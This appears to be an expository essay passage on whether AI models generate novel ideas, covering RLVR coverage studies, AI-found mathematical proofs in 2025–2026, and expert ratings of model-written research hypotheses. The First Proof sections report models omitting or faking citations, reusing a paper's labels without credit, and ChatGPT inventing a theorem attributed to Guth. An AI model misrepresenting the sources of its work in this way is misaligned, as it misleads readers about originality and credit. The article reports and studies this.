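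Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They let each model make many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model's chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of solving the problem in k independent attempts is

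pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, success on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved.

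The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 questions that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

One-attempt scores can rise while coverage falls. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, so with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. Training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average on one attempt goes from 5% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the problems. In the trained models that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Invisible Leash?*, more questions lost a right answer than gained one.

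Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on worked answers from a stronger model. Unlike RLVR, distillation raised the share of problems solved no matter how many attempts the model was given. This fits the explanation above, because a stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one would almost never have produced for a verifier to select.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argued that models make real gains even as the totals fall. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can't increase the number of problems it can solve and can only make its answers less varied. Most standard training is on such problems. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some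 became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then concentrated training on problems that the model rarely solved. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests.

| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
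| Standard RLVR | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Concentrated on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The loss of coverage therefore results from how developers usually train models, and they can avoid it. The evidence for new abilities is weaker. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain from 53.3% to 63.3% is three problems. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that seems impossible for the base model may only be very hard.

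Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offered an explanation that resolves much of the dispute. They invented four systems of algebra, disguised as, for example, ciphers and knitting instructions. They trained models only on single operations, then tested the models on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that the base models had failed 128 times, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of 60%. Gains on single steps compound over a chain. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

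With five steps, the base model would need only about 400 attempts on average, so a sceptic can say it already had the ability. With twenty steps, it would need about 29 billion, while the trained model would need about 1,250. Training has supplied log₂(0.7/0.3), or about 1.2 bits, per step, which is about 24 bits over the whole chain. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle RLVR only makes existing answers more likely. But over a long chain of reasoning, that increase can determine whether the model ever solves the problem.

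The calculation assumes that a model that can do each step can also join them, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RLVR, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and used arrangements of operations that were new to them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that knew the separate steps got better at chaining problems through RLVR only if its earlier training had included some chains.

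Studies of models' internals also suggest different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but had one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so their findings don't contradict each other.

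RLVR has nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a right answer, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems, as Wang and colleagues did with single operations, or by adding worked examples from elsewhere. It is unclear how far the experiments apply to the strongest current models, because Chen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 140 steps, and Wang and colleagues trained models of similar size for 100. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training on a larger scale, or with more interaction with an environment, might produce new ways of reasoning.

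### Pairing ideas in the background

All these methods start with a problem that someone has chosen. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposes a way for models to find ideas that nobody has asked for. He compares it to human mind-wandering, which he thinks is a source of sudden insights. A program would repeatedly draw two random items from a store of facts and ask a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. A model prompted to act as a critic would then score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas would go back into the store, where they could be paired with other items.

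A store of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs, and each new item adds another million. Almost all are useless, so searching them would be expensive. Gwern guesses, using the human brain as a rough guide, that it might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use of the model. He calls this a "daydreaming tax" and doubts that most users would pay it for an occasional insight. He suggests that AI companies might pay it and then train smaller, cheaper models on the results. He wrote the essay to explain why models had not yet made a major breakthrough. They have since made several in mathematics, but on problems people had already posed, whereas his proposal is meant to find ideas without starting from a posed problem.

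The critic is the weak point of Gwern's proposed program. If one pair in a million leads to a good idea and the critic wrongly approves one in a thousand, the store will gain about a thousand bad ideas for each good one. The program will then combine the bad ideas with everything else. Gwern raises this danger and asks whether an outside authority should review ideas before the program stores them. In mathematics, a proof checker could do part of this review by rejecting false theorems, but it wouldn't filter out true but uninteresting ones.

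## Are the mathematical discoveries of 2026 new ideas or new combinations?

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but only a search of the literature can show whether someone had already found it. This caused trouble with language models' first mathematical successes, most of which concerned the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in his papers and letters.

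### Forgotten solutions

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track the Erdős problems. On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. They thought it was the first Erdős problem a model had solved entirely on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had already solved it in a 1977 paper.

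Models often found existing solutions to problems that were listed as open. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site, its model had solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but the result is new only to the user.

Clearer cases soon followed. On 4 January Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each.

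Problem 1196, which Price solved with a publicly available chatbot, impressed specialists more. It concerns how large certain "primitive" sets can be, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Nature reports that the model's strategy surprised experts, unlike the strategies in earlier AI solutions. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

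### Unpublished problems

The surest way to rule out that a model took its solution from a forgotten paper is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that does this with questions that research mathematicians encountered in their own work and answered privately.

The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers published ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week with any AI system, and then released the solutions. They didn't grade the answers or check how much people had helped the AI systems.

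For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They again chose ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes, under an agreement that the provider would keep no data. The organisers dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. None of the models used in these initial tests solved any of the final ten problems. Four systems then worked for up to 24 hours without human help. Two or three expert referees graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

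| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems solved seven problems. A technical fault left ProofCouncil with only nine attempts, and faults also damaged some of Momus's runs.

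A proof did not have to be original to pass, but the referees commented on originality separately. They were most impressed by ProofCouncil's proof that a certain heat equation with random noise has at most one long-run statistical state. The human team had needed four to five weeks to prove this and, by its own account, the right mix of people. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313. It relied on a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, but used it differently from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. The rest of the argument used classical methods.

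One problem the systems failed on concerns weights that add up to 1, each included in a sum with probability p. For which p is the sum at least p with probability at least p? Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, said their main new idea was to connect it to an old conjecture about sums of real numbers, on which others had already proved partial results. None of the systems made this connection. ProofCouncil even derived a condition that is a case of the conjecture in slightly different notation, but didn't identify it as one. If models were simply good at combining known ideas, they should have found this kind of connection.

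No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth. ProofCouncil found some of the ideas in Guth's solution but missed the most novel one. ChatGPT made up a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth.

The organisers tested models only on proofs. They wrote that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks matters at least as much, but that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether models can do it.

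### Pairs instead of a chain

In May 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro some questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sums of whole numbers. If a number can be added to itself, the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 6 have ten different pairwise sums, which is the most that four numbers can have. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have only seven. Nathanson wanted to know how large the numbers in a list of k numbers must be for the list to have a given number of different pairwise sums. He had shown that numbers below 2^k are enough.

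Gowers (2026) reports in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model took 17 minutes to reduce this to a limit proportional to k², which is the best possible. The model used essentially Nathanson's construction, but replaced the powers of 2 with a more compact list, of a kind mathematicians already knew, whose pairwise sums are all different.

Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had obtained a limit that grew exponentially with k. He had built his lists partly from sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. These sequences have a few coincidences among their sums, and he needed to know exactly how many. For example, if 0 is also in the list, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. The drawback of these sequences is that the largest number quadruples each time another number is added.

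The model first made a routine improvement to Rajagopal's limit. Rajagopal then asked, through Gowers, whether a list of much smaller numbers could have similar coincidences. The model answered with a new construction:

- Start with numbers u₁, u₂, …, u_r that have no coincidences among their short sums.
- Add 4u₁, 4u₂, …, 4u_r to the list.

Each pair contributes the relation 4 × u = 4u, and no number belongs to more than one pair. A chain of eight numbers has seven such relations, while four separate pairs have four. About half as many relations turned out to be enough, and the numbers now grow only as a fixed power of the list's length, where the earlier limit was exponential. The final limit is of order k^(10h³). For h = 3 this is k²⁷⁰, though the true answer could be as low as k³.

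Rajagopal called the idea clever and, as far as he could tell, "completely original". He said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two, and the model found and proved it in less than an hour. Singer had constructed some lists without coincidences in 1938, as had Bose and Chowla in 1963. The new idea was to use such lists to imitate half of a geometric sequence. Gowers thought the result would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis, and noted that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's framework.

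### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid is a good arrangement. If its spacing is 1, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, such as the point 3 steps across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives about 6n pairs. Choosing the distance √1105 instead gives each point 32 such neighbours, and so about 16n pairs. Larger grids allow distances that give each point more neighbours, but this number grows very slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this, with at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

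On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. According to the announcement, as quoted in tedsanders's forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, for infinitely many n there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. However small δ is, this count exceeds that of any grid once n is large enough. The original proof did not give a value for δ.

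The grid construction already depends on number theory, because it needs whole numbers that can be written as the sum of two squares in many ways. The model used much more advanced tools from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. In a companion paper by nine mathematicians, quoted in Quanta Magazine, Gowers said he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, and Jacob Tsimerman called the construction "intimidating". In Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood describes the proof as a beautiful piece of mathematics. Hulick considered it a breakthrough for mathematics but not really for AI.

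Within weeks, other mathematicians had substantially improved the result. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another conjecture in Erdős's tradition, which held that any large set must produce either a great many different sums or a great many different products. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists four further papers that build on the proof. An isolated trick would probably not have led to so much work so quickly.

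### A group that permutations can't imitate

A group is a collection of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is "sofic" if we can approximate any finite part of it as accurately as we like with permutations of a finite set. For example, we can approximate addition of whole numbers by moving cards around a circle. "Add 3" becomes "move every card three places round", which works as long as the circle is much larger than the numbers involved. Whether every group is sofic was, in Gowers's view, one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

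In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had constructed a group that isn't sofic. This was one of ten results, and the tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, called OpenAI's non-sofic group simple and easy to describe. Yuen works on quantum computing and had a personal interest in the announcement because another of the ten results extended his graduate work. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that mathematicians had already published several proposals for building a non-sofic group, and that few experts, if any, strongly believed that all groups were sofic. OpenAI's construction built on papers from 2016 and 2019. The model therefore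 completed a search in a direction that specialists had already proposed.

### The Unique Games theorem

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns large puzzles in which each variable can take one of several values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If we know that all the rules can hold at once, we can easily find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. If at most 99% of the rules can hold together, this method may soon fail. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold together from those in which at most 1% can. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on a standard method of approximation.

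OpenAI published a model's proof on 6 October 2026, with a Lean certificate. Proofs of this kind usually encode each value with high redundancy, so that testing a few randomly chosen bits will expose an inconsistent answer. The model devised a different code from the best-known one, the long code, which uses 2^k bits to encode one of k values, or 1,024 bits for one of ten.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for many years, read the paper that night. Her husband Scott Aaronson published her text messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She described "a completely new bizarre code" with a crazy recursive construction, unlike the long code or a later short one. She complained that the paper was so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it, and that its citations were often irrelevant. She still thought a proof with a more natural code might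 exist.

Human mathematicians were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT and two colleagues rushed out a result after hearing rumours on 11 September. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they used a new error-correcting code to prove a weaker relative of the conjecture and put the paper online three days later. Because the rumours came first, OpenAI's model can't have started from the published paper.

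In this case, unlike the earlier ones, an expert judged the central construction to be new. But that was her first reaction, given in a few messages on the evening of publication, and codes that seem new often turn out to be related to known ones once people understand them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function connects the prime numbers with the points where the function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood ones, all these zeros lie within 1/2 of a certain line. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann wrote that they very probably all lie exactly on the line. The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends this to a family of similar functions.

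*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026) mentions that in August 2026 Anthropic published an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis by its model Claude. AI later proved that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 from the critical line. Nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1/2. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean version of the proof runs to 17.4 million lines.

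The code proves the theorem but is a poor guide to where the ideas came from. A formal proof spells out every routine step, so its length doesn't measure originality. A proof this long could consist of thousands of standard lemmas, or of one new concept whose consequences take many steps to work out.

### Why examples came first

By August, the most famous results from models were mostly examples, such as an arrangement of points or a group with an unexpected property. The forum thread *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* quotes a mathematician who was struck by how good machines had become at finding such examples, after one answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Gowers set out to explain the pattern.

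He began by showing that "example" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that for every sufficiently large odd number there are three primes that add up to it. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that for every n there are two n-dimensional spaces, each with its own way of measuring length, that differ from each other about as much as such spaces can. The two statements have nearly the same logical form, yet mathematicians call the first a theorem and the second an example. They differ in where the difficulty lies, because Vinogradov had to handle every sufficiently large odd number, while Gluskin could choose his spaces.

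Gowers also pointed out that mathematicians constantly look for examples when proving general statements. To prove that a sphere can't be deformed into the surface of a doughnut, for instance, they look for a quantity that stays the same under any deformation but differs between the two. He therefore doubted that models are especially good at existence statements as such.

His explanation was that models know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they do well wherever a researcher can try many ideas until one works. To find an example this way, a model can run through the standard ones, pick an object at random and show that it probably works, pick a "generic" one, or build an object step by step to satisfy one condition after another. Other ways of finding examples depend on judging whether an approach is getting anywhere, such as leaving an object unspecified and working out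 what it has to satisfy, or trying to prove the opposite and studying why the attempt fails. Gowers called this judgement "nose" and thought models still had less of it than people.

Recognizing unpromising steps early makes the search for a proof much smaller. If a proof takes twelve steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹² paths to explore. Someone who can reject eight of the ten choices at every step has only 2¹², or 4,096, left. Without that ability, a system that can try a million paths could search all the possibilities for six steps, but not for twelve.

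Gowers gave two reasons why models might be slow to acquire it. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models are trained on few examples of good and bad research decisions. And a system that can run long searches has less reason to learn to avoid them. In his sessions, GPT-5.6 Pro would often write that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one, and do so five times without obvious progress. He expected models to improve quickly and made no claim about what they would never do.

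### What the autumn added

Gowers wrote that the strongest theorems models had proved were mostly not yet at the level of the strongest examples they had found, but three months later this was no longer true.

| Result | When | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster matrix multiplication | October | A method exists that takes about n^(9/4) steps |
| Unique Games | October | A large class of puzzles is NP-hard even to approximate |
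| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | November | Every polynomial of a certain kind has an influential variable |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | November | Every zero of a certain kind lies on one line |
| VP ≠ VNP | November | No small circuit computes the permanent |
| Limit on matrix multiplication | November | No method beats the exponent 9/4 |

Only the first is clearly an example. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the third in 2009, and Aaronson reports the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The proof rules out a class of quantum speedups for problems with random inputs.

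The last two discoveries are limits on what certain kinds of computation can do, an area where researchers had been stuck for decades. The permanent is calculated from a square grid of numbers, like the determinant, but is apparently far harder to compute. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two proofs, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, published on the same day. Anthropic's shows that a circuit for an n × n permanent needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. A polynomial n^a equals exp(a·log n), so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes of the limit for matrix multiplication that he had never expected it to be much easier to prove any exponent above 2 necessary than to prove P ≠ NP.

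The autumn results overturn the pattern that Gowers observed, but they don't settle whether his explanation was right. A proof that no small circuit exists may depend on finding a suitable measure of complexity, and a model might find one by trying a great many. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also depended on finding an object, the code. Evidence that models reach such proofs without very long searches would count against Gowers's explanation.

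The reported costs are a little evidence that the model didn't search exhaustively. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results is about $200 each, similar to what the academic systems in First Proof spent on much smaller problems. A model that finds a solution among many possibilities with little computing must be rejecting most bad choices. But OpenAI described the ten as a selection, and the figure covers only those problems, so it may leave out a great deal of computing on problems the model failed to solve.

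Gowers also proposed a test. He would be confident that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 proof of an upper limit on how fast cap sets grow. That proof used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly adopted it. He expected proofs that pass the test to look natural in hindsight. The Unique Games proof is surprising enough, but it isn't natural by Moshkovitz's description. The unit distance proof led to a burst of further work, but Gowers had already seen it when he set the test and evidently didn't think it passed.

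### Are these combinations?

All five discoveries are new results. They differ in the other two grades.

| Discovery | New combination? | New concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of h numbers | Yes, old lists used to imitate a geometric sequence | A small one, on Rajagopal's account |
| Unit distances | Yes, algebraic number theory applied to points in the plane | Doubtful, since the tools existed |
| Non-sofic group | Yes, following published proposals | No sign of one |
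| Unique Games | Partly | Yes, if Moshkovitz is right about the code |
| Riemann hypothesis | Unclear | Unclear |

There is therefore a good case that the results up to August were recombinations. Schneier divided them into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Gowers noticed that experts were often amazed at first, but then decided that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

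One of OpenAI's August results was a model's proof that computing the permanent takes at least on the order of n² log log n operations, slightly more than the n² that people had established. Two readers commenting on Aaronson's blog post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* argued that the proof merely applied a method that Baur and Strassen had developed by the 1980s. One thought that any specialist asked for such a bound would have tried this method first. Aaronson asked why, then, the bound had been stuck for decades on such a famous problem. The reader answered that researchers in the best-known programme on the permanent had been studying a different measure.

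Both may be right. A technique can be available for forty years without anyone seeing that it fits a particular problem, either because the fit is hard to see or because few people looked. The second reader, who was otherwise critical, agreed that finding a way to apply the technique had taken real work, but found it hard to see the proof as a route to VP ≠ VNP. Models proved that theorem less than four months later, possibly by a different route.

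Gowers had already given the main reply in May, that much perfectly good human mathematics also combines existing knowledge and techniques. First Proof gives some unusually direct evidence for this, because the contributors described what was new in their own proofs before any system attempted them. Ted Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński called their key example a remix of the additive group of rational numbers. Milojević and Sudakov named a connection with an existing conjecture. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer combined a trick from Lentfer's doctoral work with other people's results. Another proof adapted an argument about groups to a different kind of algebra. These professional mathematicians considered their work worth publishing, and most of it combines existing ideas in new ways.

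Sucharit Sarkar wrote that the only novelty in his problem was the definition of a new kind of geometric complex, built from ways of joining letters in a word. Once they had the definition, he and his colleagues needed only a few hours to answer the question, and all four systems also answered it correctly. The models supplied a proof about a concept that people had invented. The five discoveries divided the work in the same way on a larger scale, since people had posed every one of the problems, in some cases more than a century earlier, and had judged them worth solving.

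Recombining existing ideas therefore doesn't distinguish models from mathematicians. Choosing questions and making definitions might still distinguish them, but there is little evidence about this because almost everyone has tested models on existing problems.

### Whose idea was it?

These grades depend on knowing what a model took from others, and models often cite their sources poorly. In First Proof, referees found missing or wrong citations in at least 23 of the 39 answers. The worst case was a problem about Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had adapted from his own recent paper. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his. All three correct solutions followed his paper. Two even reused its labels for points and lines without citing it, and the referees thought a journal would have treated this as plagiarism.

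Missing credit makes a proof look more original than it is. Schwartz recognised his own argument, but a referee from a neighbouring field might have praised it as new. The critics of the August result on the permanent also complained that the paper explained classical techniques at length without proper credit. False citations can make a proof look less original, because a reader may credit an old paper with an idea that came from the model. A reader may also waste time looking for a source that doesn't exist.

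Gowers thought that when a model produces what looks like a profound idea, nobody can be sure it didn't draw on a similar argument in its training corpus. He suggested experiments with weaker models trained on only part of the mathematical literature.

Unpublished work is even harder to trace, as shown by the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model. Live Science reported both positions that month in *Why would you ruin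 your career?* In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the speed can become infinite even without an outside force.

Neither account casts doubt on the theorem, but they differ on how much of the novelty came from the model. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents found the method and carried it out. If Buckmaster's is right, the agents still completed a very difficult proof, but people had chosen the approach. In a large search, that choice may matter more than any later step.

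Showing that Buckmaster's text was absent from the training data would not fully settle the question. AlphaEvolve found better Nikodym sets once it was told that they existed. A rumour that a certain method was working could similarly help the people who decide what 10,000 agents work on. An outsider would need dated records of what those people knew and every instruction they gave to rule this out.

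First Proof kept such records for its second batch. It published the systems' code, logs and answers, and its contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system that might store them. This limited it to problems that people had already solved, with proofs short enough for a referee to check in a few days.

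## How original are models' ideas in the empirical sciences?

Referees could grade the answers in First Proof by reading them, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Researchers can state a hypothesis about a disease or an enzyme in a sentence, but they need an experiment to find out whether it is right.

Protein design is a simple case. A binder is a small protein that latches onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets, and that between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. Only laboratory tests could show which designs worked. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks whatever the software, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude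 designed working protein binders* points out. A higher success rate reduces the testing needed. If designs succeed independently, testing ten with a 12% chance each gives a 72% chance of finding at least one binder, while testing ten with a 30% chance each gives a 97% chance.

Most hypotheses are harder to test than a binder, and experiments can give wrong answers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and experiments confirm 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. They will confirm 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so more than a third of the positive results will be wrong. Since running a thousand experiments is expensive, researchers usually evaluate models' ideas by asking experts to read them.

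### Ideas that look new

The best-known blind comparison of human and model research ideas is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto published in 2024. Forty-nine researchers in language technology wrote proposals, and a language model wrote others on the same topics. Reviewers from the field rated the model's ideas at about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas at about 4.8. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

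In 2025 the same team published a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, in which 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned proposal, spending more than 100 hours on it and writing a short paper. When reviewers scored the results, the model's ideas lost far more points than the human ideas and were no longer ahead. A proposed method can sound original but make no difference in practice, which is easier to discover by building it than by reading the proposal.

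In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work that 50 model-written research documents might have copied. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper's method or borrowed heavily from one without credit. Reviewers in an ordinary blind test have less reason to search so hard, and they may rate an idea as highly novel because they don't know its source.

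An idea can therefore look new to an expert even if someone has had it before, and neither kind of novelty shows whether the idea works. Some ideas may even look new because several laboratories tried them, failed and published nothing. An expert from elsewhere may then find such an idea original, and a literature search won't find an earlier version.

### Asking 6,749 scientists

These early studies covered only computer science. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026, revised August) examined biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The team invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) to judge ideas that models had produced from those papers.

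For each paper, a model extracted the research puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence too similar to those hypotheses, so that the text wouldn't reveal them. They then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses based on the remaining puzzles and backgrounds. Each author received the five that differed most in meaning and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing the author would be to adopt them.

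6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. That is about one participant for every 18 papers, but the participants resembled the other authors in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI. They rated only the models' ideas, so the study doesn't repeat Si's comparison and can't show whether people would have done better. Nobody tested whether the ideas were true. The study does add evidence from other sciences, a comparison between kinds of model, and enough ratings to test automatic measures of novelty.

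Nineteen of the models answered directly, five reasoned at length first, and two were "deep research" agents that could search the web. The models that answered directly proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, which Bao and colleagues call a "hivemind". Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, so asking models from several companies gives less variety than one might expect. Reasoning models proposed more varied hypotheses, and their size alone did not explain the difference. In the revised abstract, the team describes the reasoning models' diversity as human-like. In an earlier version, they drew no robust conclusion from the comparison with people, so the evidence that reasoning increases variety is stronger than the evidence that it makes models' hypotheses as varied as scientists'.

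The models in the study included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, all well behind the current ones. The strongest models now reason before they answer, so a narrow range of ideas is probably less of a problem than it was. The measure is also approximate, because it converts each hypothesis into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which may partly reflect differences in wording.

When a model's idea resembled a scientist's own hypothesis, the scientist tended to rate it as less novel but more likely to be true, and was more willing to adopt it. A one-point rise in an idea's rated probability of being true increased that willingness about two and a half times as much as a one-point rise in rated novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, although they didn't rate the ideas' quality any lower. Training a model to produce ideas that scientists want to adopt would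 therefore reward it for familiar ideas.

### Hypotheses that nothing will happen

A null hypothesis claims that there is no effect, relationship or difference, for instance that a supplement does not improve sleep. Scientists rarely proposed one in their papers, and every model proposed them even less often. Searching the web did not help the deep research agents propose them more often.

A model can turn any hypothesis into a null one by adding the word "not", so the hard part must be choosing which effect to deny. Suppose geneticists think there is a 5% chance that two randomly chosen genes interact. Learning that they don't interact provides only 0.07 bits of information, because the geneticists already expected it. If doctors think there is a 90% chance that a drug works, learning that it doesn't provides 3.3 bits. A good null hypothesis contradicts something that people in the field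 expect, so proposing one requires knowing what they expect and having some reason to doubt it.

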